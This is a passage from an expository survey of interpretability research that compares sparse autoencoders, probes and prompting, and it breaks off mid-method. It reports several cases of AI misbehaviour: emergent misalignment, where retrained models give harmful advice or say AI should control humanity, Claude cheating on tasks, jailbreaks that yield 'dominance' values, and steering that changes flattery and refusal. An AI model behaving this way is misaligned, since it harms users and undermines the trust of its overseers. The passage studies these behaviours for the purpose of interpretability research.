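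The autoencoder probes did better than the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the tasks. Someone who tried every method on spare data and kept the best one for each task would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average accuracy on new data would have fallen slightly. The researchers had expected features to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, but found no consistent benefit in those conditions either. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similarly weak result when they tested sparse autoencoders on harmful requests that differed from the training examples, and that result helped persuade Google DeepMind to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

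Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering with 500 concepts on two Gemma models. For detection, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how well each response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. If these ratings are *c*, *i* and *f*, the overall score is

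3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

so a poor rating on any of them lowers the score sharply.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
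| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The simplest method, subtracting one average from another as Anthropic did for its emotion directions, was the best at detection. But counting the words in each text scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough for most of the detection task. Good detection also didn't guarantee good steering, since the trained probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder.

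Most of the autoencoder's trouble with detection came from how its features were named. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from existing automatic descriptions of those features, which should have favoured the autoencoder. When they used labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap with the best method. The autoencoder usually had a useful feature for the concept, but often under a different name. Choosing a better feature for detection didn't improve steering.

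Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering by matching features to the tags people had put on online forum posts, such as "baseball". These features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, a method of lightly retraining a model, but less well than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag, so their test covered easier concepts than Wu and colleagues' 500. Prompting also did better on these easier concepts.

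### Probes for known concepts, autoencoders for unknown ones

Peng and colleagues argue that the poor results and the promising ones come from different tasks. In the tests by Kantamneni and by Wu, researchers specify a concept and use a method to detect it or to steer with it. In other studies, researchers start with a question and look for the concept that answers it. For example, a publisher might want to know what makes people click on headlines. The answer could be surprise, which everyone understands but the publisher had not thought of. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the one that matters.

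They recommend sparse autoencoders for finding unknown concepts and accept that probes and prompts may be better for using known ones. They don't rule out autoencoders for known concepts, where some newer results have been more positive.

The recommendation makes sense given how the methods work. An autoencoder's features contain no more information about a token than the original activation, and usually less, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activation imperfectly. A probe trained on the activations to detect one concept can use the information missing from the reconstruction, but it can't provide a list of other concepts to consider.

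An unreliable feature is also less of a problem in a search. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector of surprise, but it may still give a researcher the idea that surprise matters. The researcher can then test that idea without the feature, by labelling headlines for surprise and checking whether the surprising ones get more clicks.

Kantamneni and colleagues give a reason for caution, because simple probes sometimes led them to the same discoveries as autoencoders. An autoencoder feature that did well at telling human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most to punctuation. The probe had needed only the labels "human" and "ChatGPT", and nobody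 had specified punctuation as a difference.

In another case, a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences, and many of those labels looked wrong. An ordinary probe also exposed such errors, but it was much less accurate than the feature on the mislabelled sentences, probably because it was trained on those labels. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders have another advantage, which is that a dictionary can divide a difference into several separately named features, while a probe gives one overall direction for it.

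In the emotion study, researchers could divide the work as Peng and colleagues suggest, keeping a probe for "desperate" and using a sparse autoencoder to look for explanations missing from the 171 words. They could rank the autoencoder's features by how well each separates runs in which Claude cheated from runs in which it didn't, as Beattie and colleagues did with butterflies. If persistence explained the cheating better, a feature for it might appear near the top, and they could then use steering to compare it with "desperate".

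## What data-driven methods found that predefined lists missed

Researchers have used data-driven methods to look for missing categories in a chess program, image networks, language models and large collections of text. Several of these searches found something useful that nobody had put on a list. But showing that a list missed a category requires trying the list on the same system. Researchers have seldom done this, and have come closest in the chess work.

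### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether it had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. Their list included the components of the scoring function in Stockfish 8, a chess program that relies on rules written by people, and 116 other concepts that they programmed themselves. Each concept is a function *c*(*z*) that gives a number for any position *z*. One of the simplest is

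*c*(*z*) = 1 if the player has both bishops, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took positions from human games and trained a probe for each concept at each layer, using versions of the network saved at different stages of training. Most concepts followed the same pattern. The probes did badly on the untrained network, so they were not simply computing the concept themselves. Their results began to improve after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, results improved with each layer up to about the tenth of 20 blocks, then stayed level.

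The list was good but may have been incomplete. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's later layers either choose a move or compute features outside the list. Some concepts also became harder to read from the activations as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read during training, then harder again. Its measure of material, the value of the pieces on the board, also became harder to read after about 100,000 steps.

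The probes' largest errors also revealed a difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In 12 of them, the estimate was much better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. AlphaZero's network had apparently factored in the capture before it happened, while Stockfish's function had not. The researchers found this by examining where an imported category failed, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with lasting emotions.

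### Concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts without using a predefined list. People had already learned ideas by studying AlphaZero's games, but Schut and colleagues object that those people were interpreting the games in human terms.

To decide where to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. For each layer, they counted how many independent directions the activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the grandmasters' in the last layer of the main network and in a layer that helps choose the move. The raw descriptions of AlphaZero's positions covered fewer directions than those of the grandmasters' positions, so the difference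 did not come from AlphaZero's positions being more varied to begin with. The researchers therefore concentrated on these two layers, which come after the point where McGrath and colleagues' probes had stopped improving.

AlphaZero plans by exploring possible sequences of moves and estimating how good each one is. Schut and colleagues compared the best sequence with clearly worse ones from the same position. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation at step *t* of the best sequence and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse one, they looked for a vector *v* such that

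*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step.

Among the vectors that met this condition, they looked for the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so the search has to exclude it. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Nobody had to specify what the plan was about, because AlphaZero's evaluations determined which sequence counted as better.

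The vectors then had to be both teachable and novel. A vector was teachable if examples of it helped another AI agent, which did not know the concept, improve faster at similar positions. It was novel if it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

In one of the resulting examples, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say the concept is hard to name without oversimplifying it, but they roughly describe it as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

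The researchers taught the concepts to four grandmasters by showing them examples with AlphaZero's solutions. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports how often each player found AlphaZero's moves before and after the teaching. Each player worked on 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
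| First | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages, which fit 12 puzzles before and 12 after for the first three players, and 16 before and 16 after for the fourth. If those counts are right, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would help show how much.

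The study is still unusually strong evidence for a data-driven category, because experts could use what the researchers had found. It is less clear that McGrath and colleagues' list had missed it. Schut and colleagues tested novelty against human games, and a concept could be absent from those games because people know it but rarely use it. The new concepts also often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. Researchers could measure how much is new by rebuilding each vector from the directions *w*ⱼ for the concepts on the human list:

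*v* = Σⱼ βⱼ*w*ⱼ + *r*.

The remainder *r* is the part of *v* that no combination of listed concepts can produce, so |*r*|²/|*v*|² is the share of *v* that the list misses. A small share would mean that the list already contained the concepts needed to closely approximate *v*, and people had failed to combine them. That would still be worth discovering, but it would be a different kind of gap from a missing concept.

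### A detector in image networks and in mice

Researchers found an unexpected type of neuron in a vision model without first testing a formal list. Scientists had long known of brain cells that respond to edges, and many artificial networks learn edge detectors too. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a less familiar type of neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that also contains the curve detectors. These neurons respond when one side of a small image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred, which often happens at the edge of an object, such as a sharply focused animal in front of a blurred background.

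Schubert and colleagues found the neurons by examining photographs that activated them and images generated to activate them as strongly as possible. They then tested their interpretation with artificial patterns and traced the connections from earlier neurons that respond to fine or coarse detail. They also found similar neurons in other image networks, which suggests that the detector is not specific to one training run.

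A person could easily have thought of this category, since photographers use the same contrast to make a subject stand out. If someone had listed it, a probe would probably have found it. The discovery therefore shows only that inspection can suggest a category people could have imagined but were not looking for.

In *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), Ding and colleagues recorded neurons in mice that were looking at pictures, then trained an artificial network to predict the responses. They used the network to generate varied images that should strongly excite a particular neuron, then tested those images on the mice. To excite many of the neurons, one part of the area each neuron responds to had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other part could contain a texture whose exact position did not matter. In natural pictures that excited these neurons, the border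 between the two parts tended to follow boundaries between finer and coarser detail.

These cells do not match the artificial neurons exactly, because they also require the fixed pattern. But finding a related detector in an animal is better evidence than finding it in another image network. Image networks often share training pictures and designs, whereas a mouse's visual system developed very differently.

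### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

Researchers have also used features to explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They may give harmful advice or say that AI should control humanity. Someone looking for the cause with a predefined list of concepts might have started with those related to the training data, such as security flaws or careless programming.

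In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI instead asked what had changed inside the model. They ran the original GPT-4o and retrained versions on the same prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to compare their activations. If *f*ᵢ is the average activity of feature *i*, they ranked the features by

*f*ᵢ(after training) − *f*ᵢ(before training).

They then steered the model with the features that had increased most, to see which ones affected its behaviour. This step is important because retraining changes many features, including some that reflect only the new style or subject matter.

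The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text in which morally questionable characters were speaking. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm or satire. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misbehaviour. The feature's activity also helped predict whether a model would become misaligned. The evidence for this category is strong because the interventions worked in both directions.

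The result suggests an explanation that a list of programming concepts would have missed. A model that learns to write insecure code may partly be learning to imitate the kind of character who would write it, and that kind of character behaves badly in other ways too. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that training selects and refines characters the model has already learned from text.

But a list of character types could easily have included a villain. To show that the unlabelled search was necessary, researchers would need to compare the toxic persona feature with a probe for "villain" or "malicious character", built from labelled examples as Anthropic built its emotion directions. A researcher might also have reached the same hypothesis from behaviour, without a sparse autoencoder, by reading enough of the working that OpenAI's reasoning models write out before answering. After such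 training, some of these models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona". Steering would still have been a useful way to test the hypothesis.

### Values in ordinary conversations

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers looked for values in ordinary use for *Values in the Wild* (2025). From a sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude, they kept the roughly 308,000 in which its answers involved some judgement. A language model identified the values expressed in these answers, such as "clarity" or "healthy boundaries". The researchers grouped the resulting 3,307 values by similarity into increasingly broad categories, ending with five.

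The last column of the table gives the closest matches among Schwartz's ten types of human value.

| Anthropic's category | Share of values expressed | Closest types in Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Practical, such as professionalism and efficiency | 31% | Achievement, in part |
| Epistemic, such as accuracy and transparency | 22% | Self-direction, in part |
| Social, such as fairness and community | 21% | Benevolence and universalism |
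| Protective, such as safety and preventing harm | 14% | Security, in part |
| Personal, such as growth and authenticity | 11% | Self-direction and stimulation |

The two largest categories in Anthropic's results, which make up more than half of the total, fit Schwartz's list least well. Schwartz defines achievement as personal success, whereas a professional answer from Claude serves the user's aims. Self-direction includes curiosity and independent thought, but not giving accurate information or admitting uncertainty. Schwartz's power and tradition types have no broad category of their own in Anthropic's results.

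These differences may reflect Claude's job more than its character. People ask an assistant to edit reports and explain things, so its replies will often express clarity and thoroughness. A study of recorded conversations with human accountants or librarians might give similar results. Researchers would need to apply the same method to human professionals to find out whether Schwartz's list fails to describe Claude in particular or people at work in general.

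The five categories alone don't show how badly Schwartz's list would have done on these conversations. A fair test would have people or models code the same replies with both lists, then compare how well each coding predicts something else, such as which requests Claude refuses. Ye and colleagues made this kind of comparison for safety scores, and their own five values did only slightly better. Anthropic checked the extraction by having people review a sample of the values the language model had identified, and the reviewers nearly always agreed with the model. That supports the individual labels, but not the choice of five categories over some other number.

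The rare values are a better example of what a predefined list can miss. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so a researcher might have measured only those three qualities. But the data also contained small clusters of values such as "dominance" and "amorality". Anthropic's researchers think most of them came from jailbreaks, in which users find ways around a model's safeguards. A low average score for harmlessness might have shown that something was wrong, but from the clusters the researchers could also get an idea of what it was and see which conversations to read.

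### What predicts clicks and votes

All these studies examined the behaviour or internals of an AI system. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva and colleagues used similar tools to study people. They asked what distinguishes headlines that attract clicks from those that don't, and Republican speeches in Congress from Democratic ones.

Earlier researchers often started with a hypothesis. Robertson and colleagues, for example, tested whether negative headlines attract more readers. Movva and colleagues instead derived their hypotheses from the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted clicks or political party, and turned the automatic description of each feature into a hypothesis.

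The dictionaries learned from these texts contain some features that a political scientist might have listed, such as tax cuts for the wealthy and the national debt. Peng and colleagues also give less obvious examples from Congress, including criticism of inaction, phrases emphasising absence, and people called Katie or Kathryn. The selection step makes a large dictionary manageable, since most features will be useless for any given question.

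Movva and colleagues compared their method with asking a language model for hypotheses, sorting texts by topic, looking for common phrases, and selecting features without a sparse autoencoder. On real data, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the others, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answers, the method recovered more of them.

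Leaving out the autoencoder made the results worse, which is good evidence that it helped. However, the comparison was mainly between automatic methods, so it doesn't show that experts who had studied headlines for years would have written a worse list. A data-driven search may still be valuable if experts would have taken longer to produce the same list, or would have left out concepts that seemed too trivial to test.

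The approach can also uncover problems in the data used to train AI systems. Developers often train models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Peng and colleagues describe a study that searched such data for features that predicted which response people preferred. It found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer using a predefined list would have been more likely to check for toxicity than for environmental sustainability.

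Another study compared two versions of OLMo 2, an openly available language model, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Hardly anyone would put that on a list of abilities to compare. But it also matters little in practice to most users, so unexpected categories aren't necessarily important.

Features can also reveal when a model represents something. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The model seemed to plan its rhyme instead of improvising at the end of the line, and further interventions supported this. "Rabbit" is an ordinary human concept, but it appeared in a surprising place, and a researcher with a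 "rabbit" probe would have found it only by guessing that the probe was worth trying there.

### The same two dimensions of emotion

Emotion is the main case in which data-driven methods have recovered human categories. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axes of their 171 directions resembled valence and arousal, and other researchers have reported the same two dimensions using different methods. However, the methods were not free of human categories, so this agreement is not purely data-driven evidence that models organise emotions as people do.

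In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the AxBench team) began with 26 categories of human emotion. For each category, they chose up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" for joy, and found which sparse autoencoder features the words activated in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They did this separately in English and Chinese. They therefore used a predefined list of human categories to select data-driven features.

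The selection was also very broad. For Gemma in English, it included 8,249 of the roughly 16,000 features in the dictionary. Many of these presumably represent things other than emotion. The selection for fear alone had 986 features, and the researchers used 45 of them for steering.

The researchers then placed thousands of words in a three-dimensional space and found that every dimension correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal. But the program that constructed this space also used the emotion labels. If it groups words for joy together and words for grief together, an axis from pleasant to unpleasant is likely to appear. Statistical significance adds little evidence, because with 9,215 English words a correlation of only 0.05 would pass the researchers' test.

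A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers used the features to predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces did about as well as the whole dictionary, and better than features in neither. Predictors trained on these shared features in one language also worked in the other, though less accurately. So the models carry information about valence and arousal that is partly shared between languages. The features outside both spaces may have done worse because they respond to few single words of any kind. The researchers could check this by using the same groups of features to predict something unrelated to emotion, such as how long ago a word entered the language.

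Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions using model activations, without specifying valence or arousal. They started with Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category. They had Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B classify the comments, and recorded the activations for those that the models classified correctly. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. They then used a standard method to place the emotions on a flat map that matched these distances as closely as possible.

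The map had a V shape, with neutral at the bottom, positive emotions along one arm and negative ones along the other. Some psychologists draw human emotions the same way, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. Choi and Weber compared the maps with people's ratings of 17 emotion words. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of the 80 in Llama 3 70B, a much larger model.

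People still chose the emotion categories and decided which comments expressed them. Gemma agreed with those labels on only about 19% of comments and Mistral on about 14%, and the maps left out the rest. The maps therefore could not show whether the models group some of those comments by a principle of their own. Choi and Weber report that their findings also hold when they measure distance directly from average activations, without classifiers. This makes the method less dependent on supervised training, but the averages still use the human categories.

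Their results also don't suggest that two dimensions are enough. To measure how widely the variation was spread, they used the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along axis *i*. The ratio is 2 if two axes share all the variation equally. For Gemma it was about 17, and the highest possible value for the 20 emotions in its map is 19. So valence and arousal were at most the most prominent part of a much more complicated arrangement.

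However, Choi and Weber's distance measure could have exaggerated the complexity. Gemma's classifiers separated the average pair of emotions with over 90% accuracy, so most of the distances were nearly equal. Twenty points that are all the same distance apart need 19 dimensions, with equal variation along each. When classifiers can easily separate every pair, the arrangement therefore looks complex even if some emotions are much more alike than others.

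### What the agreement is worth

The agreement is some evidence for valence and arousal. Similar patterns appeared in several families of models and in two languages, when the emotions could have been arranged by topic or by how formal the language was. These two dimensions are a good starting point for a rough description of how a model distinguishes emotion words. They may also affect behaviour. Choi and Weber cite work by Sun and colleagues, who steered models along valence and arousal and changed how often they refused requests or flattered users.

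How far the agreement supports a stronger claim depends on the alternatives. Suppose the claim is that a model uses valence and arousal to organise its own conduct, and the alternative is that it has only learned how people use emotion words. The evidence favours the claim by a factor of

*P*(match, if the claim is true) / *P*(match, if the alternative is true).

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledged that language alone could produce the pattern, so a match is likely either way and the ratio is close to 1.

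AlphaZero could not have learned the importance of capturing a queen by copying people, so when probes found human chess concepts in it, the best explanation was that those concepts help a player win. A language model's emotion concepts may be just as useful to it, but we can't infer this from their resemblance to human ones, because the model may have copied them from the human descriptions of emotions it learned from.

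The studies' agreement on how emotions are arranged also doesn't settle whether emotion is the best subject to study. Every arrangement started with emotion words or texts that people had labelled with emotions. Sorting such material can show that fear is closer to anger than to joy, but it can't produce a category such as sarcasm if nobody included it. OpenAI's researchers found sarcasm among the features behind emergent misalignment because they started with a change in the model's behaviour and searched a general dictionary of features for the ones that had changed with it.

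A similar search could be a fairer test of valence and arousal, two dimensions from human psychology. Researchers could start with a dictionary trained on ordinary conversations and find the features that best predict whether an assistant flatters users, refuses requests or cheats. They would then ask people to rate the pleasantness and intensity of the texts that activate those features. If the ratings explained much of what the features predicted, the search would have found valence and arousal even though it could have found something else.

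## Whether discovered categories belong to the model or to the method

A dictionary of features comes from a training procedure with many settings, so a researcher who searches it for the cause of a behaviour can choose only among the features that the procedure produced. OpenAI's researchers found a "toxic persona" in theirs, but different settings might have produced different features. *The Anthropic Problem* raises a similar objection about emotion words. Researchers can test this objection by changing the procedure and keeping the model, to see whether the same features appear again, or by applying the same procedure to an untrained model.

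### Same model, different features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed.

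Features have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that gave each feature in one dictionary its own partner in the other and made the pairs as similar as possible on average. They measured the similarity of two directions *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = *u* · *v* / (|*u*||*v*|),

which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

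The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features, even by this fairly generous standard. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia with new seeds. On average, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing each time, the share missing from all eight would be

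(1 − 0.42)⁸ ≈ 0.013,

or about 1%. Features must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they return, with some appearing almost every time and others hardly ever.

The features that don't reappear can still make sense to people. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately which texts would activate the feature. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any one training run probably misses many interpretable features.

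This matters most for claims that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model will never lie. A dictionary with no feature for lying would offer little reassurance if training it again with a different random seed might have produced one.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of a dictionary also affects its categories. Where a small dictionary has one broad feature, a larger one may have several narrow features, which researchers call splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. They trained a probe on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature hardly improved the probe for N but improved it sharply for L, which suggests that two features divided the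 L words between them.

In absorption, a general feature develops odd exceptions. A feature for words that begin with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because using one feature for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate features, as it did for patterns that always occur together. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that already includes the letter, so the general L feature isn't needed for that word. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features.

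The penalty alone can cause the gap at "lion", even if the model represents the letter in "lion" just as it does in other words. Similarly, if one common kind of deception had its own feature, a general deception feature might stay inactive whenever that kind occurred.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks is open to similar mistakes.

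If nothing in a model's activations predicted cheating, each test at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 5% chance of a false finding. About 9 of the 171 emotion words would then appear to predict cheating, as would about 6,550 of the features in a dictionary of 131,072. A data-driven search needs the stricter correction because it tests many more candidates.

Correcting for the number of tests does not solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews with some accuracy, because even a random network passes on information about the words it receives. Researchers should therefore compare a trained network with untrained ones as well as with random guessing. If they test *B* random networks and *n* of them score at least as high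 as the trained one, the probability of such a result under the random hypothesis is

(1 + *n*) / (1 + *B*).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5%. This check applies equally to an emotion probe and an unlabelled feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained and randomised models. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each feature. In many settings, the scores for the randomised models were similar to those for the trained models, especially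 for large models.

Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing, so the descriptions did need some structure to succeed. In a random network, the same word always starts from the same numbers, and this may be all that a dictionary needs to find a feature for it. Such a feature is a real pattern in the text rather than something the model has learned.

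Training did make a difference that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token *i*. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. A feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was active across several languages and on pictures, would be hard to explain as a by-product of random weights.

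### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature started with a random direction, and training could turn it by no more than about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction). They compared this version and two stricter ones with freely trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. The results closest to those of the freely trained autoencoders mostly came from the first version.

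| Test | Freely trained | Closest partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These tests clearly can't certify that a dictionary contains the right features. But the partly random version could still learn a good deal. At the limit of 0.8, each direction has the form

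*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *r* is the random starting direction and training can choose *u* freely at right angles to it. The finished direction then has a similarity of 0.6 with *u*. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

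Those lower scores are still surprisingly high for random directions, and the design of the fact-changing test helps explain why. The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A separate program learns which of more than 70,000 features to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and with that many it can probably find a combination that works even if no single feature means anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

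Their work also suggests why results differ between seeds. They noticed that in ordinary training the directions stay near their starting points while the reconstructions of the activations quickly become accurate. If training can succeed with small adjustments to random directions, different starting points will lead to different dictionaries.

### Shapes that a dictionary can detect

A dictionary would reflect the assumptions of its design even if it came out the same every time. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions about the shape of a concept that are built into several designs.

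In the standard design, a feature is active when *w* · *x* + *b* is greater than zero, which means on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that a model marks three categories by the amounts 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. A feature for the middle category alone would have to be inactive at 1 and 3, so that

*w* + *b* ≤ 0 and 3*w* + *b* ≤ 0.

Adding these and dividing by two gives 2*w* + *b* ≤ 0, so the feature would also be inactive at 2. Therefore, no amount of training can make a feature of this kind pick out the middle category.

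Designs that keep only the *K* most active features allow more flexible boundaries, because whether a feature is kept depends on how active the others are. But they use the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Concepts in real models seem to differ in how many they need. Some models represent truth along one direction and the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues found that existing designs missed concepts that did not fit the designs' assumptions, and built a new design that recovered some of these concepts.

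*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions the assumption that concepts are directions. An alternative kind of dictionary treats concepts as points and rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. For the circle of days, the usual approach would give a few directions that together span the plane, while the alternative would give landmarks around the circle. Both could reconstruct the activations well, but researchers would report different categories depending on which they used. The emotion probes also rely on the assumption that concepts are directions, because each emotion gets one direction.

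### Putting names to features

Naming a feature can reintroduce human categories, even if nobody used them to find it. Contreras kept five factors in his questionnaire for models partly because they were easy to interpret. A language model asked to describe a feature in a short phrase will likewise tend to choose a concept that already has a short name.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example of how a neat name for a feature could mislead. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, the *Transformers* films and Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Someone might have called it "transformation" and taken it for an abstract concept. A dictionary of 131,072 features had separate features for the word "transform", the film franchise and the electrical device. They were probably combined in the smaller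 dictionary because it had too few features to separate them.

A sensible name also does not show that a feature is important to the model. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries were partly random, yet they included features with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

A better test would compare rival names for the same feature. If one person calls a feature "fear" and another calls it "danger", researchers can write one text about a calm climber on a deadly slope and another about a man terrified of a harmless spider, and see which one activates the feature. The usual scoring method compares texts that activate a feature with random texts that don't, so both names could score well and researchers wouldn't learn which was better.

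### A human theory and a model's internal workspace

Sometimes a theory of the human mind guides the search from the start. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Global workspace theory holds that the brain does most of its work through specialised processes that we can't observe in ourselves, and shares a small amount of information with all of them at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the unnoticed circuits that adjust a reader's posture with a mental image the reader can describe.

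Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation *h* at one token would affect the final layer at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

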